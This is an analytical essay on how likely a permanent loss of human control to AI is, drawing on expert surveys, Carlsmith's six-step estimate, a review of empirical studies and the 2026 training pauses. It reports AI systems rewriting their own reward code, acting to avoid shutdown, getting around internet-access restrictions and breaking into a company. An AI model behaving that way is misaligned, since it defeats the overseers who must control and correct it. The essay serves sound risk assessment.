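Nobody can estimate the chance of a permanent loss of human control by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because it has never happened. Researchers have instead asked experts for their opinions, multiplied the probabilities of separate steps and tested AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such probability estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They are right that a figure such as 10% is only somebody's opinion, however precise it looks. But a government that spends nothing on preventing these scenarios is also acting on an opinion about how likely they are, so it still matters which opinions have good reasons behind them.

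### Which scenarios experts expected

The most direct comparison of scenarios is now six years old. In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56%) replied. The results appeared in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each scenario was to be the cause. These were the average answers, with war and misuse combined:

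| Scenario | Average probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligent system takes over | 16% |
| Many systems pursue proxy goals (*What failure looks like*, part 1) | 18% |
| Many systems seek influence, then fail together (part 2) | 16% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The scenarios received nearly equal probabilities on average, but individual answers varied widely. About 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* adds that people worried slightly more about scenarios from their own field, so policy researchers leaned towards war and misuse.

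Each of these figures is a scenario's share of the total probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median respondent put that total at about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios half of the total, which implies very roughly a 5% chance of an AI takeover.

The survey's results can't be used to rank the five types in the comparison above. The survey had no separate option for obedient AI that gradually leaves people without influence, or for accumulated damage, and "something else" received a higher median than any named scenario. A permanent dictatorship might count as misuse. The researchers also acknowledged that their scenarios overlapped, and that "due to AI" was ambiguous because it included catastrophes that people could have prevented by using more AI.

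More recently, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years, not how probable they were. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents thought AI-assisted misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% thought the same of authoritarian control of populations and of growing inequality, and 46% of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This suggests that many researchers take dangers that could contribute to rule by a few at least as seriously as those that could contribute to an AI takeover. But people can worry about misinformation because it is common, without thinking that it could permanently end human control.

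### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to derive a probability from an argument. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had.

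| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
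| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the individual probabilities can produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would give 12%, and lowering each by ten points would give 2%. Anyone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two steps practically certain would get about 10% without changing any other number.

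Soares, reviewing the report, put the risk at 77% or more, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it well under one in a million. Soares objected partly to the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, which can lead to what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People estimate each step without properly imagining a world where the earlier steps have already happened, so the product comes out too low.

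For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of two later failures has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has only a 10% chance. The average chance of each failure is 38%, so a careless forecaster would calculate

0.4 × 0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 6%

But both failures following from hard alignment has a probability of

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

This is a mistake in estimating the steps, not in multiplying them, and Carlsmith asked for probabilities that assumed the earlier steps had happened. Imagining those steps properly can also lower an estimate. By his fifth step, AI has done more than a trillion dollars of damage. That warning might persuade governments to shut the systems down, so a takeover that came without one would be more dangerous.

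The breakdown is more useful for finding where people disagree than for its final figure. It covers only AI systems that seek power. Collapse, human dictatorship and gradual loss of influence to obedient AI systems would all add to the chance that most people lose their say in humanity's future.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It asked respondents how likely future advances in AI were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this English wording, which is from the 2023 survey. Portfolio reports that the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the new survey.

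The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can shift a long way when a few of them move from 5% to 10%. The spread of answers is more informative. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since about three-quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more, a level of risk that few people would accept when flying.

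The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought each one was on its own. It also leaves respondents to judge whether a comfortable life under AI rule would be "similarly" severe.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. About half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or higher. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was below 10%, the share of all those invited who put it at 10% or higher would be only about one in twenty. This is unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because they publish less than they used to.

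Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others refused for the same reason, the results would overstate concern among researchers. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

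A bigger problem is that answers depend on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is very hard to justify. People who answer so differently about the same technology probably don't have a settled probability of losing control to it either.

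Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such events are likely to be worried already.

### Forecasters and company insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the difference. Superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars a year or two away may not carry over to events without precedent, and expertise in machine learning does not make someone good at forecasting politics.

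The institute also found that the wording of a question can affect the answers. In a survey it published in 2023, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when the question gave the odds of other rare events for comparison.

In late spring 2026, the institute asked forecasters about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Such a catastrophe is easier to define than loss of control but different from it, since people could lose all their influence without anyone dying.

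The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known to give a number. The poll is too small to settle the question, but declining to give a number is a reasonable answer that most surveys don't record.

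Some people who work on AI safety at the leading companies give high estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

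These people have seen systems that the public hasn't, and their predictions of extinction seem unlikely to be advertising. But most of them chose careers in AI safety because they already thought the danger was serious. Nanda gave his estimate in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, which acknowledges that its sample is not representative. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that Palisade found people through its own contacts, and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed.

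Estimates also depend on what people expect others to do about the danger. In the 2020 survey, the typical estimate rose from about 10% to around 25% if respondents assumed that nobody made a special effort to reduce the risk. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the technology but give very different estimates because one expected governments to act and the other didn't.

### What the experiments support

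Tests of AI systems can show whether they have the abilities that an active loss of control would require. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies to find out how good this evidence is. They looked at eight properties:

- agency, the ability to plan and act independently
- autonomous replication, or copying itself and keeping the copies running
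- goal misgeneralisation, a form of inner misalignment
- persuasion
- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score the system
- self-preservation, in the sense of resisting shutdown
- situational awareness, such as knowing that it is in a test
- strategic deception.

Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure. For example, a model may recognise a published test from memory rather than from understanding its situation. Content validity is whether the study covers the whole property. A test of winning short debates, for instance, covers only one part of persuasion. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

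Uuk and colleagues rated a study "speculative" if it was insufficient in any of these respects. If it was reasonable in at least two, they could rate it "highly plausible" as evidence for a property or "highly implausible" as evidence against it. They rated the rest "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", then combined the studies of each property.

Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies on it gave conflicting evidence, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible". Loss of control overall was rated "weakly plausible".

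Research on reward hacking shows why the positive results are only limited evidence. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that models can progress from cheating at tasks to changing their own reward, but not that they would do so after ordinary training. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in invented crises and found that they acted to avoid being shut down. But harmful action was the only way to protect the goal they had been given, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were set.

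"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event, so the term doesn't imply that the event is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues also didn't estimate how the eight properties might combine. They defined loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, which is much less severe than humanity permanently losing control of its future.

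The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so its conclusion was already out of date when it appeared. The conclusion on situational awareness may be the first to change. Three studies counted against situational awareness and two in favour, and more generous scoring would have reversed the result. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence of agency and reward hacking than most of the 19 studies, because the agents attacked a real company and nobody had designed the test to make them do it. It provides much less evidence about self-preservation or replication.

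Uuk and colleagues left out passive loss of control, so even a much stronger verdict would not show whether people might hand over their influence voluntarily. We would also learn little from it about collapse or dictatorship. They suggest that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous properties responsibly with high external validity. For example, the most realistic test of whether a system could survive on the open internet would be to release it there, which nobody should do.

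### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed case for expecting people to stay in control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. After someone invents a better method, companies must turn it into products, and organisations must then change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. Electric power took about 40 years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs arranged around a central steam engine. Hospitals and power companies also have legal and safety reasons to adopt AI slowly.

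Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use this time to develop ways of controlling AI that don't require perfect alignment, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. Companies have a selfish reason to do this, since a system that ignores instructions is bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor think that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. They also doubt the treacherous turn scenario, because a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major decisions.

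Many researchers seem to share this outlook. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for jobs. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about a problem that is already happening.

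The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strongest against a sudden takeover, because a brilliant system would still lack power outside the laboratory. But AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for slower institutions, such as hospitals, to adopt AI. Trying a system on minor tasks first also protects people only if the tests can detect deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case does much less to rule out a gradual loss of influence, which could easily take 40 years. Supervising AI will keep people in control only if they understand what they are approving and can afford to refuse, and competition may make refusing expensive. They can reply that laws have often stopped companies from cutting corners to compete, though such laws may be harder to pass once workers have lost their bargaining power.

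The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Business surveys still showed many companies getting little profit from AI, as expected if adoption is slow. OpenAI failed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in despite strong commercial reasons to do so, but its staff could still stop the agents and tighten the safeguards. People often responded to accidents with earlier technologies in the same way.

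### The pauses of 2026

Several of these scenarios assume that developers will continue despite clear warnings, but two leading companies paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

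OpenAI went further after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on September 20. The Associated Press reported that the company was pausing training of its latest models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

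These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up a product launch while its rivals were free to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that companies exaggerate how much they need their rivals to slow down too, and could simply stop. According to Smartmania, he also puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, so he apparently doesn't expect them to stop.

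The early pauses are limited evidence because they required little sacrifice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is responsible, meaning that it would stop for as long as necessary in a real emergency. If a responsible company would certainly have paused for two weeks, and a less responsible one would have done so 60% of the time to reassure regulators and customers, then the pause raises the chance that the company is responsible to only about 63%. The withheld release is better evidence because it probably required a larger sacrifice.

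The September incident also came only weeks after OpenAI had resumed training with stronger controls. A company can stop training without knowing how to continue safely, and if it has to stop repeatedly, it will find each pause harder to justify to its investors.

Political support for a slower pace may be growing. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said that slower development would make them most optimistic, and as many preferred faster development. In a later survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they are only weak evidence that opinion has changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national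 security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. Officials who hold that view might support a pause, though they might also fear that China would not join it.

No company has yet had to switch off a system that hospitals, banks and armies could not work without. The pauses mostly affected models in training or internal use, while customers kept the models they already had. The pauses also followed incidents that people had noticed, and no AI system is known to have tried to prevent a pause. A much harder test would be to withdraw a widely used model for a year because of disputed evidence, while a rival offered customers a replacement.
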